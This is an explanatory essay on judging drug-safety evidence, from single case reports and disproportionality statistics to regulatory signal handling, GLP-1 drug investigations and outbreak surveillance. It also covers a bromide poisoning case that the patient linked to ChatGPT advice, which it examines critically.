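Some reports need no score. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a single well-documented case can settle whether a drug caused a reaction, and describe four kinds of case in which it does:

- The drug itself is in the lesion. The HIV drug indinavir can crystallise in urine, and chemical analysis can show that a patient's kidney stone consists of it.
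- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when a chemotherapy drug leaks from a vein and destroys the tissue around it.
- A test on the patient reproduces the damage. Doctors can put a suspected drug on a patch of skin, shine ultraviolet light on it, and compare the result with patches that lack the drug or the light.
- A live vaccine or a contaminated product infects the patient, and the laboratory shows that the microbe in the patient is the one in the product.

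None of these depends on timing, and each would be almost impossible without the drug. They still need careful interpretation. The diuretic triamterene can form a kidney stone, but a small amount of it may also settle on an existing stone, making the drug what Aronson and Hauben call an "innocent bystander".

The main objection to trusting case reports is that journals publish a selected few. Suppose a thousand patients with unexplained dizziness stop and restart a harmless drug, and in 50 of them the dizziness happens to follow the drug. Those 50 will look like positive rechallenges. If a handful of their doctors write up these cases and nobody writes up the other 950, the literature will contain several convincing reports of a reaction that doesn't exist. Venning saw a similar danger with blood disorders and suggested a registry of every case, not only those in which a doctor suspected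 a drug.

The objection is serious for reports that rely on timing, recovery or rechallenge, because coincidence can produce all three if enough patients take the drug. It has little force against Aronson and Hauben's cases, because a kidney stone made of indinavir doesn't form in someone who never took indinavir, however many other kidney stones go unpublished. Because of selection, though, even a definitive case can't show how often the reaction happens, and Aronson and Hauben agree that measuring the risk takes formal studies.

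### Thalidomide and the AstraZeneca vaccine

Some reports fall between those definitive cases and the ordinary suspicious ones. They become convincing after a few patients because the illness is both rare and distinctive. The sedative thalidomide is the best-known example. Rawlins notes in *Case Reports* that the first indication that it harmed unborn babies came in a 1961 letter to *The Lancet* from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician. He gave the usual rate of congenital abnormalities as about 1.5%, and reported severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. If those rates were right, each affected baby had a likelihood ratio of about 13, and three of them would multiply the odds that the drug was harmful by more than 2,000.

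The type of malformation was stronger evidence than the rate. Many of the babies had severely shortened or missing limbs, a malformation so rare that most obstetricians had never seen it. In West Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently come to suspect thalidomide, and its manufacturer withdrew it there in November 1961, before McBride's letter appeared. Nobody had run a controlled trial, but coincidence could not explain why so rare a malformation was appearing in the children of women who had taken the same sedative.

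Sixty years later, doctors recognised a new clotting disorder from similarly few patients. Some people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, also called ChAdOx1 nCoV-19, developed both blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (2021) described 11 patients in Germany and Austria. Nine were women, and the patients' median age was 36, according to Johns Hopkins' summary of the study. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (2021), published the same day, described five Norwegian health workers who fell ill 7 to 10 days after their first dose.

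The combination resembled a known reaction to heparin, a blood thinner. In rare patients, heparin provokes antibodies against a protein called platelet factor 4, and these activate platelets and cause clots. All five Norwegians had high levels of such antibodies, although none had taken heparin before falling ill. The Norwegian researchers proposed that the five had a rare, vaccine-related form of the heparin reaction. By the time Norway paused the vaccine, 132,686 people there had received a dose, according to CIDRAP's *Studies suggest link between blood clots, AstraZeneca COVID vaccine*.

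The Naranjo scale would have understated the evidence that the injection caused these patients' clots. It adds points if a reaction improves when the drug is stopped or returns when the drug is given again, but a single injection cannot be stopped and nobody would repeat it. A patient with no other explanation for the clots would score 2 for timing, 2 for the lack of an alternative cause and 1 for objective evidence. The total of 5 is the lowest score rated "probable". The antibody did the most to identify the disorder, but it would add only the same 1 point as any other laboratory confirmation.

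A larger study then compared the number of clots after vaccination with the number expected from rates in the general population. *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S* followed 281,264 vaccinated people in Denmark and Norway, who had 59 clots in the veins when 30 were expected. Clots in the veins that drain the brain, which are much rarer, were about 20 times as common as expected, an excess of 2.5 per 100,000 vaccinations. The study covered nearly all the Norwegians vaccinated before the pause, so it presumably included the five patients and isn't an entirely independent test.

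The kind of clot also matters when judging a single case. About half of the 59 clots would have happened without the vaccine, so if we knew only that a vaccinated person had an ordinary clot, the chance that the vaccine caused it would be about 50%. By the same calculation, the chance for a clot in the veins of the brain is about 95%.

### Wakefield's twelve children

In February 1998, the British surgeon Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues published a case series in *The Lancet* about as large as the German and Austrian one. *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* described 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of them, the parents or a doctor linked the first behavioural symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The researchers wrote that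 they had not proved a link, but Wakefield publicly called for separate vaccines, and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

Even if every detail had been accurate, the series would have been very weak evidence. Nearly all British children received the vaccine early in their second year, and parents often first notice signs of autism at around that age. Suppose 600,000 toddlers are vaccinated in a year, 1 in 500 of them is autistic, and the dates when parents first notice signs are spread evenly over the 12 months after the injection. Of those 1,200 autistic children, about 46 (1,200 × 14/365) would show their first signs within two weeks of the vaccine by coincidence. A clinic known for its interest in the question could easily find eight of them.

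The dates were also unreliable. Parents had to recall when a gradual change began, sometimes years later, and a parent who suspects the vaccine may remember the change as starting just after the vaccination. The children had no antibody or other marker that could have distinguished vaccine-induced autism from any other case.

The details turned out to be inaccurate. The journalist Brian Deer compared the paper with the children's medical records and reported in the *BMJ* in 2011 that five of the 12 had shown developmental problems before the vaccine, although the paper described all 12 as previously normal. Three of the nine children reported to have regressive autism had no autism diagnosis. Deer also found that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had paid Wakefield. *The Lancet* had retracted the paper in February 2010, Britain's General Medical Council struck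 Wakefield off the medical register that May, and the *BMJ*'s editors called the work fraudulent.

Cohort studies, which follow large groups of people over time, tested the claim itself. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen et al., 2002) followed 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998, of whom 440,655 had received the vaccine. The vaccinated children's risk of autism was 0.92 times that of the unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.24. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) repeated the comparison for 657,461 Danish children born from 1999 to 2010, including 6,517 with autism, and found a ratio of 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02). That result is hard to reconcile with an increase in risk of more than about 2%. For this vaccine, "no evidence" of a link with autism means that adequate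 studies found none.

### A poisoning with two causal claims

A single report can contain a strong causal claim and a weak one. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. He later said that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online, which he ate for three months.

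That bromide made him ill is close to certain. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. Bromide poisoning is a long-established illness, and he had several of its less obvious signs, including new acne, unsteadiness and great thirst. A standard blood test also showed an impossibly high chloride level, because the instrument mistakes bromide for chloride. He recovered over three weeks once he was in hospital. The recovery is the weakest part of the evidence, since doctors also gave him an antipsychotic drug and he had vitamin deficiencies from a very restrictive diet, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. (The Naranjo scale, which its developers did not intend for poisonings, would give him 8 points at most, one short of "definite".)

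There is much less evidence that ChatGPT's advice led him to bromide. The doctors never saw the conversation and write that they can never know exactly what he read. They relied on the man's own account, which he gave as he recovered from psychosis. According to the report, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

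Their test makes the man's account more believable, because it shows that the model could produce such an answer. It doesn't show that he received the same answer, that he asked about food, or that he wouldn't have taken bromide without it. He had already decided to give up chloride after his own reading. ChatGPT probably played some part, but a headline such as Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* doesn't distinguish the bromism, which a blood test supports, from the ChatGPT advice, which rests on the man's recollection. One case also can't show how often chatbots give dangerous dietary advice, or whether newer models still do.

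### What became of 63 reports

Most published case reports never receive the kind of follow-up that the MMR claim did. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, searched in 2003 for later studies of the 63 new suspected reactions that five medical journals had published in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of the 63 (83%) in detail. Controlled studies supported the suspected link in three cases.

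The survey doesn't show what share of the 63 case reports were right, because no one tested 52 of them. If all 52 suspicions were false, the three supported ones might be the only true ones, or about 5% of the total. If all 52 were correct, at least 55 of the 63 would be true, or 87%. The survey is compatible with either figure and with anything between them. The 11 reports that were evaluated don't settle the rate either, because an evaluation that produced no supporting controlled study may have been inconclusive, and researchers don't choose at random which suspicions to pursue.

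A suspicion can go untested for reasons unrelated to its truth. The reaction may be too rare to study, or nobody may want to pay for the work. Sometimes the report is so persuasive that it ends the research. Venning's survey included liver damage from the antidepressant phenoxypropazine, which its manufacturer withdrew because of the damage, so no one could confirm the link.

Reference works were no better a guide to which suspected reactions had been confirmed. Of the 48 drugs listed in the sources that Loke and colleagues checked, one British compendium had added the suspected reaction for 15 and another for seven. In each book, only one of the added reactions had been confirmed. A side effect that a patient finds on an official list may therefore be based on the same unverified case report that prompted the patient's question.

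Six years may also be too short a wait to tell whether a report will be confirmed. One of the 19 weaker reports from 1963 linked oral contraceptives to heart attacks, which are common enough that doctors could easily have put the link down to coincidence. Researchers first verified it seven years later, and doctors generally accepted it only after 13 years and further controlled studies.

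## How many reports become a safety signal

Doctors publish only a few of the reactions they suspect, but they and their patients send many more to regulators as short reports, which regulators search for patterns. No fixed number of reports makes a safety signal. Three can be enough for a statistical flag, while hundreds can mean nothing if as many would have occurred by coincidence. The effect of a report from the woman with irregular periods would depend mostly on the other reports in the database and on what investigators found when they followed them up.

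### From report to regulatory action

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, one of the world's largest databases of suspected reactions. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), it holds nearly 17.9 million cases, and nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines already in use arrived in 2025. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes how regulators deal with them:

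1. Detection. Staff read individual reports, run statistics on the whole database, or both, to find possible new effects.
2. Validation. They decide whether the evidence justifies further work. They remove duplicates, check whether the product information already lists the effect, and look for the features that strengthen a single case, such as consistent timing and a positive rechallenge.
3. Confirmation. Within 30 days, a member of EMA's safety committee or the country responsible for monitoring the drug decides whether the whole committee should examine the signal.
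4. Assessment. The committee decides how urgent the question is and then weighs all the available evidence, including trials and laboratory studies.
5. Recommendation. The committee advises what to do, which may be a new warning, a restriction on use, or nothing.

Few potential signals reach the safety committee. In 2025, EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 27 validated by national regulators and 33 by EMA, or roughly one in 36 of those EMA had reviewed.

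An assistant that called a safety signal "confirmed" or "refuted" without explaining the word's official meaning would mislead most readers. A "confirmed" signal is one that the committee should discuss, and EMA states that confirmation does not imply a causal relationship. A "refuted" signal is one for which the assessors could not establish a causal link "at that point in time", which is weaker than showing that no link exists.

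Validation also requires material that outsiders rarely see. Cutroneo and colleagues note that the public version of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database omits the written account of each case because it could identify the patient. A researcher, or an assistant with a search tool, can run statistics on the public data in seconds but can't read the cases to check whether they make sense.

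### Three measures of disproportionality

Disproportionality analysis checks whether people report an event more often with one drug than with the other drugs in a database. Suppose a database holds a million reports:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 (a) | 988 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 (c) | 997,000 (d) | 999,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

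PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 12/1,000 ÷ 2,000/999,000 ≈ 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

ROR = a/b ÷ c/d = 12/988 ÷ 2,000/997,000 ≈ 6.05

The two are almost equal whenever the event makes up a small share of the reports.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number we would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. The event accounts for 2,012 of the million reports, so 1,000 reports about an unrelated drug should include about 2.01 of them. In the form that Cutroneo and colleagues give, the IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, or log₂(12/2.01), which is about 2.6. In practice, analysts usually add half a report to both numbers:

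IC = log₂((12 + 0.5)/(2.01 + 0.5)) ≈ 2.3

An IC of 0 means the event turns up exactly as often as expected. Each additional point doubles the frequency, so an IC of 2.3 means the event turns up about five times as often as expected.

The extra half-reports hardly affect large counts but pull small ones strongly toward the expected number. In Bayesian terms, they represent a prior belief that the drug is ordinary, which only accumulating reports can overcome. Suppose a drug and an event are both so rare that we expect 0.01 reports of the pair. A single report is then 100 times the expected number, which looks alarming. But a large database contains many such pairs, and among 10,000 of them, about 100 would have a report by coincidence alone. Adding the half-reports reduces the ratio for a single report from 100 to about 3 (1.5/0.51).

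Cutroneo and colleagues list the usual thresholds for a signal. For the ROR, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed 1, with at least three reports. Analysts can apply the same rule to the PRR, or require a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. For the IC, the lower end of the interval must exceed 0.

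The example passes easily. The interval for its ROR runs from 3.4 to 10.7, and its chi-squared statistic is about 45. If the database held only 250 reports about the drug and three of them described the event, the PRR and ROR would not change and would still pass. The IC would drop to 1.8 and fail, because the lower end of its interval would be just below zero.

### Why a ratio of 6 is not a sixfold risk

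A risk is the share of users who suffer an event, but the table above doesn't show how many people took the drug. The ratio would be 6 whether the twelve reports came from 10,000 users or 10 million.

The ratio can also change when the risk does not, because it compares reports with other reports. Suppose the drug's users send in another 5,000 reports of nausea. The original event now makes up 12 of the drug's 6,000 reports, or 0.2%, the same share as for other drugs, and the PRR falls from 6 to 1. Reports about other drugs can also hide the event, which specialists call masking. If a scandal about a different drug added 10,000 reports of the same event, the PRR for the first drug would again fall to about 1. Masking is one reason Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a disproportion as an endorsement of a drug's safety.

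Most reactions go unreported, and doctors report some more readily than others. If they reported one in twenty cases of every reaction to every drug, the missing reports would cancel out of the ratio. But if they reported the event six times as readily with this drug as with others, and reported everything else equally readily, the ratio would be 6 even if the drug had no effect on the event.

Publicity can cause that. If a news story prompted eight of the twelve reports, the other four would have given a ratio of only about 2. Cutroneo and colleagues describe how the withdrawal of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin led to more reports of muscle breakdown with other statins. They add that recent studies have found publicity to be less of a problem for signal detection than researchers once thought. Analysts can check for the effect of publicity by seeing whether the reports came before or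 after the news.

The illness being treated can also produce a false signal. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes early analyses that linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to acute kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers compared SGLT2 inhibitors with similar drugs instead of with the whole database, and later studies suggested that they may even protect the kidneys. The paper also describes disproportionately frequent reports of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, with statins. An FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increase in risk.

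Finally, researchers can test hundreds of events at once. If someone checks a harmless drug against 400 events and applies a 95% confidence interval to each, the lower end will exceed 1 for about ten of them by chance. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) point out in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* that this takes little time or expertise, since the data are public and online calculators do the arithmetic. A researcher can keep testing events until a result looks publishable.

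Tests of how well these ratios track real risks have given mixed results. Loke and colleagues describe one that compared the ratios for 125 adverse effects with Cochrane reviews of the same effects and found only a weak correlation. In another, the ratios agreed well with observational studies for 15 drug reactions, but the researchers had chosen reactions already established well enough for European regulators to act on. That agreement may show that the ratios are roughly right when a reaction is real, but it doesn't help anyone tell from a ratio whether a reaction is real.

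The method is most useful for rare, serious events that drugs often cause, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm. Studies of health records work better for events that are common even without the drug, such as heart attacks and cancers, according to Cutroneo and colleagues. Irregular periods are common too, so the woman could learn little from a high ratio for her weight-loss drug.

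### Signals that nobody follows up

Since regulators opened their databases to the public, academics have published many disproportionality analyses. Yoon Kong Loke, who led the 2006 survey of 63 case reports described in the previous section, wanted to know what happened to the suspicions these analyses raised. Loke and colleagues collected analyses from 2017 to 2021 that had screened a drug for any kind of side effect and reported a new suspected reaction. They found 56 such reactions to 24 drugs, and in June 2023 they searched for later studies that had tested them.

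No later study had confirmed any of the 56 suspected reactions. A later cohort study had examined one of them, a link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, and found no association. Other researchers had cited the original analyses a median of seven times, but none of the citing papers had evaluated the suspected reaction in detail. The other 55 suspicions are therefore unresolved rather than refuted, like most of the 63 case reports. Some of the analyses were less than two years old at the time of the search, and Loke and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up studies might still be under way.

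Readers of the original papers might not realise how uncertain the findings were. Loke and colleagues report that other researchers examined 100 published disproportionality analyses and judged that 40 described a cause and effect in their abstracts or conclusions. Hammad and colleagues add that 78% of a sample of 100 analyses lacked clear definitions of the cases, the reactions or the comparison drugs, and that 32% did not state the threshold for a signal. An assistant that relied on an abstract with causal language could easily pass on a reporting ratio as an "increased risk".

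Specialists responded with READUS-PV, a checklist of what a published disproportionality analysis should disclose. Experts from universities, industry and regulators agreed on its contents over several rounds of consultation. The checklist makes weak analyses easier to spot. Hammad and colleagues welcome it but doubt that it will do enough, because better reporting does not remove bias from the data and nobody has yet shown that the checklist reduces false alarms. They want regulators to lead a consortium that would set standards for validating signals and decide what researchers should share publicly about signal detection. All four work for the drug manufacturer Takeda, which has an interest in fewer public alarms. Their criticism of the method is sound, but limiting what outsiders publish could also delay the discovery of real harms.

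### Two suspicions about the same drugs

Semaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist. These drugs imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. In the past few years, regulators have investigated whether they cause suicidal thoughts or non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION). In NAION, blood flow to the optic nerve falls and the patient suddenly loses vision in one eye, sometimes permanently.

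European regulators accepted NAION as a side effect of semaglutide but found no causal link with suicidal thoughts, even though Britain had received more reports of suicidal or self-injurious behaviour than of NAION. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts* (2024) lists 28 British reports of such behaviour with semaglutide and 23 with the related drug liraglutide by April 2024. Pharmacy Business gives a total of three British reports of NAION with semaglutide between 2018 and August 2025.

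The three reports probably covered only a minority of the British cases. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) gives the usual rate of NAION in people over 50 as 2.3 to 10.2 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, if 500,000 people of that age took semaglutide for a year, we would expect 12 to 51 cases even if the drug caused none. In both investigations, regulators needed trials and cohort studies as well as the reports.

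#### NAION

The suspicion became public in July 2024, when Hathaway and colleagues published a study of patients seen by neuro-ophthalmologists at one American institution. Pharmacy Times gives the results as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event occurs in two groups. Among patients with type 2 diabetes, NAION occurred 4.28 times as fast with semaglutide as with other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 11.29). Among overweight patients, the ratio was 7.64 (2.21 to 26.36). The ratios are large, but the intervals are very wide, and patients at a specialist eye clinic are not typical of people who take semaglutide.

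An assistant asked about it that August could have said that one study had found a link, that nobody had yet confirmed it, and that the condition is rare. Four times the usual rate in people over 50 would still be less than 1 in 2,000 a year, although people with diabetes start from a higher rate. It could also have said that any sudden loss of vision needs urgent attention, which would have been good advice even if the study was wrong.

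The Danish Medicines Agency received its first reports that summer. It urged EMA's safety committee to investigate after two studies of Danish health registers appeared, according to its *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*. When EMA announced the review in January 2025, two recent observational studies suggested an increased risk and two others did not (EMA, 2025). An assistant could then have said that the evidence conflicted and that European regulators were investigating. It would have been false to say there was no evidence, though the evidence fell far short of showing that semaglutide causes blindness.

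In June 2025, the committee concluded that NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide, which means it may affect up to 1 in 10,000 users. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports that large studies of people with type 2 diabetes suggested the drug roughly doubles the risk, adding about one case for every 10,000 people who take it for a year. From then on, an assistant could have told European users that semaglutide can cause NAION, cited the estimate of added cases, and explained that patients with confirmed NAION should stop the drug. A model with a knowledge cutoff in spring 2025 would still have called the question open unless it searched for newer information.

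The extra risk may be higher for some patients. *New-Onset Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy and Initiators of Semaglutide* compared US veterans with diabetes who started semaglutide with others who started an SGLT2 inhibitor. Over a median of 2.1 years, 0.29% of the semaglutide group developed NAION, compared with 0.13% of the others. That is 16 extra cases per 10,000 people, whereas EMA's figure would imply about two over the same period. Both studies found twice the risk with semaglutide, so most of the difference is because NAION was already more common among the veterans.

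On 9 November 2026, the FDA required a warning for every drug in the class, including tirzepatide. Its own evidence was weaker than one might expect for such a broad decision. Pharmacy Times reports that the agency pooled 126 randomised trials with 134,253 patients and found only 15 probable cases, ten in patients taking a GLP-1 drug and five in those taking a placebo. After adjusting for the longer total treatment time in the GLP-1 groups, the rate was about 1.7 times as high as in the placebo groups. If the drugs had no effect, ten or more of the 15 cases would still fall in the GLP-1 groups by chance about one time in four.

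The FDA also studied insurance and health records. Compared with SGLT2 inhibitors, GLP-1 drugs had a hazard ratio of 1.19 (0.91 to 1.54), which is compatible with no increase. Compared with DPP-4 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drugs, the ratio was 1.43 (1.02 to 2.01). The agency gave weight to published observational studies too, and said the rigorous ones consistently found an increased risk. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) calls the risk "potential", a more cautious word than EMA's.

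(Secondary sources can garble such results. The record study found 26 to 32 cases per 100,000 person-years in the three drug groups, but The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) gives the figures as numbers of events. A reader, or an assistant that retrieved the article, would conclude that the whole study had found 89 cases.)

The estimates have fallen since the first study, from about four to about two and then, in the FDA's record study, to between 1.2 and 1.4. This is partly because the FDA's figures cover the whole class, while EMA's cover only semaglutide. But we should expect some decline anyway, because a first study gets attention when its estimate is high, and estimates are more likely to be high when luck has pushed them up. The IC shrinks small counts for the same reason. An assistant that presented "four times the risk" as settled in 2024 would have overstated it, even though the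 suspicion itself held up.

Some results still contradict the signal. *Beyond efficacy*, a review of these drugs, cites a study of US military health records in which people with diabetes who took semaglutide had a lower risk of NAION than those on other drugs (odds ratio 0.36). It also cites a Danish and Norwegian study that found a higher risk (hazard ratio 2.81), and concludes that the signal is real but small. It is less clear that the whole class shares the risk. In October 2025, Australia's advisory committee decided that the evidence might support a link with semaglutide but not with dulaglutide or tirzepatide, although the country's regulator, the TGA, then added information about NAION to the documents for all of them. An assistant should tell someone who takes tirzepatide that the FDA's warning covers their drug and that the evidence for semaglutide is stronger.

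#### Suicidal thoughts

The other investigation began a year earlier, in July 2023, when EMA started a review after the Icelandic regulator passed on case reports of suicidal thoughts and thoughts of self-injury in people taking liraglutide and semaglutide. The agency said it was not yet clear whether the drugs, the patients' underlying conditions or other factors were responsible, according to The Pharmacist. An assistant could have said much the same, and advised anyone having such thoughts to get help at once without waiting for regulators to determine the cause.

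At the time, the American labels for Saxenda and Wegovy, weight-loss brands of liraglutide and semaglutide, warned about suicidal thoughts. According to FDA (2026), the labels had carried the warning since the agency first approved the products, because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. The diabetes versions, which contain the same substances, had no such warning. An assistant that checked the weight-loss labels might have mistaken the warning for evidence that the suspicion was right.

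The early reviews left the question open. BioSpace's *EMA Requests More Data from GLP-1 Drugmakers in Suicidal Ideation, Self-Harm Probe* reports that in late 2023, EMA's safety committee said "no conclusion can be drawn" and asked the manufacturers for more data. According to Deccan Herald (2026), the FDA found no link in a preliminary review in January 2024 but could not rule out a small risk because the individual trials contained few cases. At that point, an assistant could have said that a large effect looked unlikely and a small one remained possible.

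In April 2024, EMA's committee concluded that the available evidence did not support a causal link. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) mentions two studies of electronic health records among the evidence, one of them EMA's own. The committee left the product information unchanged but told manufacturers to keep monitoring. An assistant could then have answered "probably not" and cited the review, while noting that the FDA had not finished its own.

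The FDA finished its review on 13 January 2026 and asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, a brand of tirzepatide. It had pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in either, or in depression, anxiety or psychosis. It had also compared more than 2.2 million people with diabetes who started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, and found no increase in intentional self-harm among those who started a GLP-1 drug.

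This is good evidence against a substantial effect, but it has gaps. The FDA's announcement gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large an increase the studies could have missed. The larger study included only people with diabetes, while the warnings were on weight-loss products. However, the FDA saw no increase in the subgroup who also had obesity. Insurance claims record self-harm that leads to treatment, so they leave out most suicidal thoughts.

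On 1 December 2025, six weeks before the FDA's decision, Australia's TGA did the opposite and extended its warning about suicidal thoughts to the whole GLP-1RA class. The regulator's database held 72 reports of suicidal ideation by that September (Australian Pharmacist, 2025). But *TGA issues new safety alerts for GLP-1RA class* (Koehn, 2025) reports that the TGA's advisory committee had found insufficient evidence that the drugs were the cause. The TGA said it extended the warning to make the information consistent across the class.

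In early 2026, an assistant that relied only on official labels could therefore have told a patient in Sydney that semaglutide may cause suicidal thoughts and a patient in Chicago that it does not. It would have been better to tell both patients that large reviews in Europe and the United States had found no causal link, and that the Australian warning was a precaution.

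## When to raise an alarm before the facts are known

A woman who remembers turning off the stove may still drive home to check, because the drive takes ten minutes and a fire could destroy her house. How probable a danger is and whether to act on it are separate questions, and the second depends on how much harm each mistake would do. People often confuse the two when they argue about early signals, where one side may be right that nobody has proved the danger and the other right that the stakes are too high to wait for proof.

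### The action threshold

Suppose a signal has a probability p of being true. If it is true, acting on it saves B compared with doing nothing. If it is false, acting on it costs C. The average gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when p(B + C) is greater than C, so the rule is to act when

p > C/(B + C)

B and C can be in any unit, such as deaths or days of illness, as long as both use the same one.

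Some precautions do so little harm that they are worth taking even when the suspected danger is probably not real. Suppose a doctor suspects that a new drug damages the liver, and a blood test would catch the damage early. If an unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm and early detection brings 50 units of benefit, the test is worthwhile when the probability that the suspicion is correct exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The suspicion that we raised to 17% using Bayes' rule in the first section would easily justify the test. Rough estimates are good enough here, because halving the benefit to 25 would raise the threshold to only about 4%.

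Stopping an effective medicine is different. Suppose a heart medicine prevents 20 deaths a year among 10,000 patients, and a suspected side effect would kill 30 of them if it were real. If the side effect is real, stopping the medicine avoids 30 deaths but brings back 20, so B is 10. If it isn't, stopping causes 20 deaths. The threshold is therefore 20/(10 + 20), or 67%. At a probability of 17%, taking all 10,000 patients off the medicine would cause about 15 more deaths than it prevented, on average. If the side effect would kill only 10, stopping would be a mistake even if the side effect were certain to be real.

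Precaution can itself cause deaths, which is the usual objection to it, and the heart patients are an example. C already includes these deaths. The 20 people who would die without the medicine make up all of C, and they also reduce B from 30 to 10. The formula leads to a bad decision only if someone leaves them out, which is easy to do because a death from an untreated heart condition doesn't look like the result of a warning. A commenter on *Heuristic* makes the same point about shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, separating the question of whether there is a fire from the question of how to weigh deaths from trampling against deaths from burning.

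Repeated false alarms are a harder problem. If an agency warned the public whenever a probability passed 2%, as many as 49 in 50 of its warnings could be false, and people would stop listening. Each false warning would then make the next true one less effective. If that raised C from 1 to 5, the threshold would rise to 9%. Public warnings therefore need more evidence than quiet steps such as asking a hospital what its doctors have seen.

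The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Waiting does little harm when a hazard is stable. But if infections double every five days, they grow sevenfold in two weeks, and acting then prevents much less harm.

### How event-based surveillance works

Health agencies have traditionally watched for outbreaks by counting cases that a laboratory has confirmed. According to *EpiGIS pro*, these counts often lag behind an epidemic by days to weeks. They also can't include a disease that nobody has a test for. Event-based surveillance starts instead from unverified reports, such as news stories, rumours and doctors' messages. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, and PAHO's *Epidemic intelligence* describe similar steps. (PAHO, the Pan American Health Organization, is the World Health Organization's office for the Americas.)

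1. Collection. Software gathers articles from news sites, government pages and other public sources, and sorts them by subject.
2. Triage. Trained staff discard irrelevant and duplicate items. They keep those that meet set criteria, such as an unexpected cluster of illness or deaths, and call them signals.
3. Verification. Staff compare the signal with other sources and ask the country concerned whether it is true.
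4. Risk assessment. They estimate how far the event could spread and how much harm it could do.
5. Alert. They drop the event, keep watching it, offer help or warn other countries. In rare cases, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency.

Governments must report some events even if the cause is unknown. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds WHO's member states, require a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that meets at least two of four criteria: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

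ProMED and EIOS are two of the main tools for spotting outbreaks early. The International Society for Infectious Diseases runs ProMED, where expert moderators publish outbreak reports and add their own comments. EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources), which WHO launched with partners in 2017, automatically collects articles, including ProMED's posts, for analysts around the world to screen.

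Very few of these items lead to a verified event. Each month, WHO's systems retrieve 9 million items and its staff scan about 60,000 of them, according to Fitzner (2025) in *Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence*. The table compares WHO's figures with those from PAHO and South Korea's disease control agency.

| Source and period | Items | Signals | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzner, WHO, each month | 9 million | about 1,000 | 40 highlighted, 35 verified |
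| PAHO, 2024 | more than 2 million | 1,418 | 150 recorded, 92 substantiated |
| Kim and colleagues, June to October 2023 | 99,945 | 2,844 | 425 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each organisation defines an event differently. The Korean agency counts any verified report of a possible threat to South Korea, including updates on outbreaks it already knew about. Still, WHO retrieves roughly 257,000 items for each event it verifies. An alarming news story that an assistant finds through a search is like one of the unverified items in the first column.

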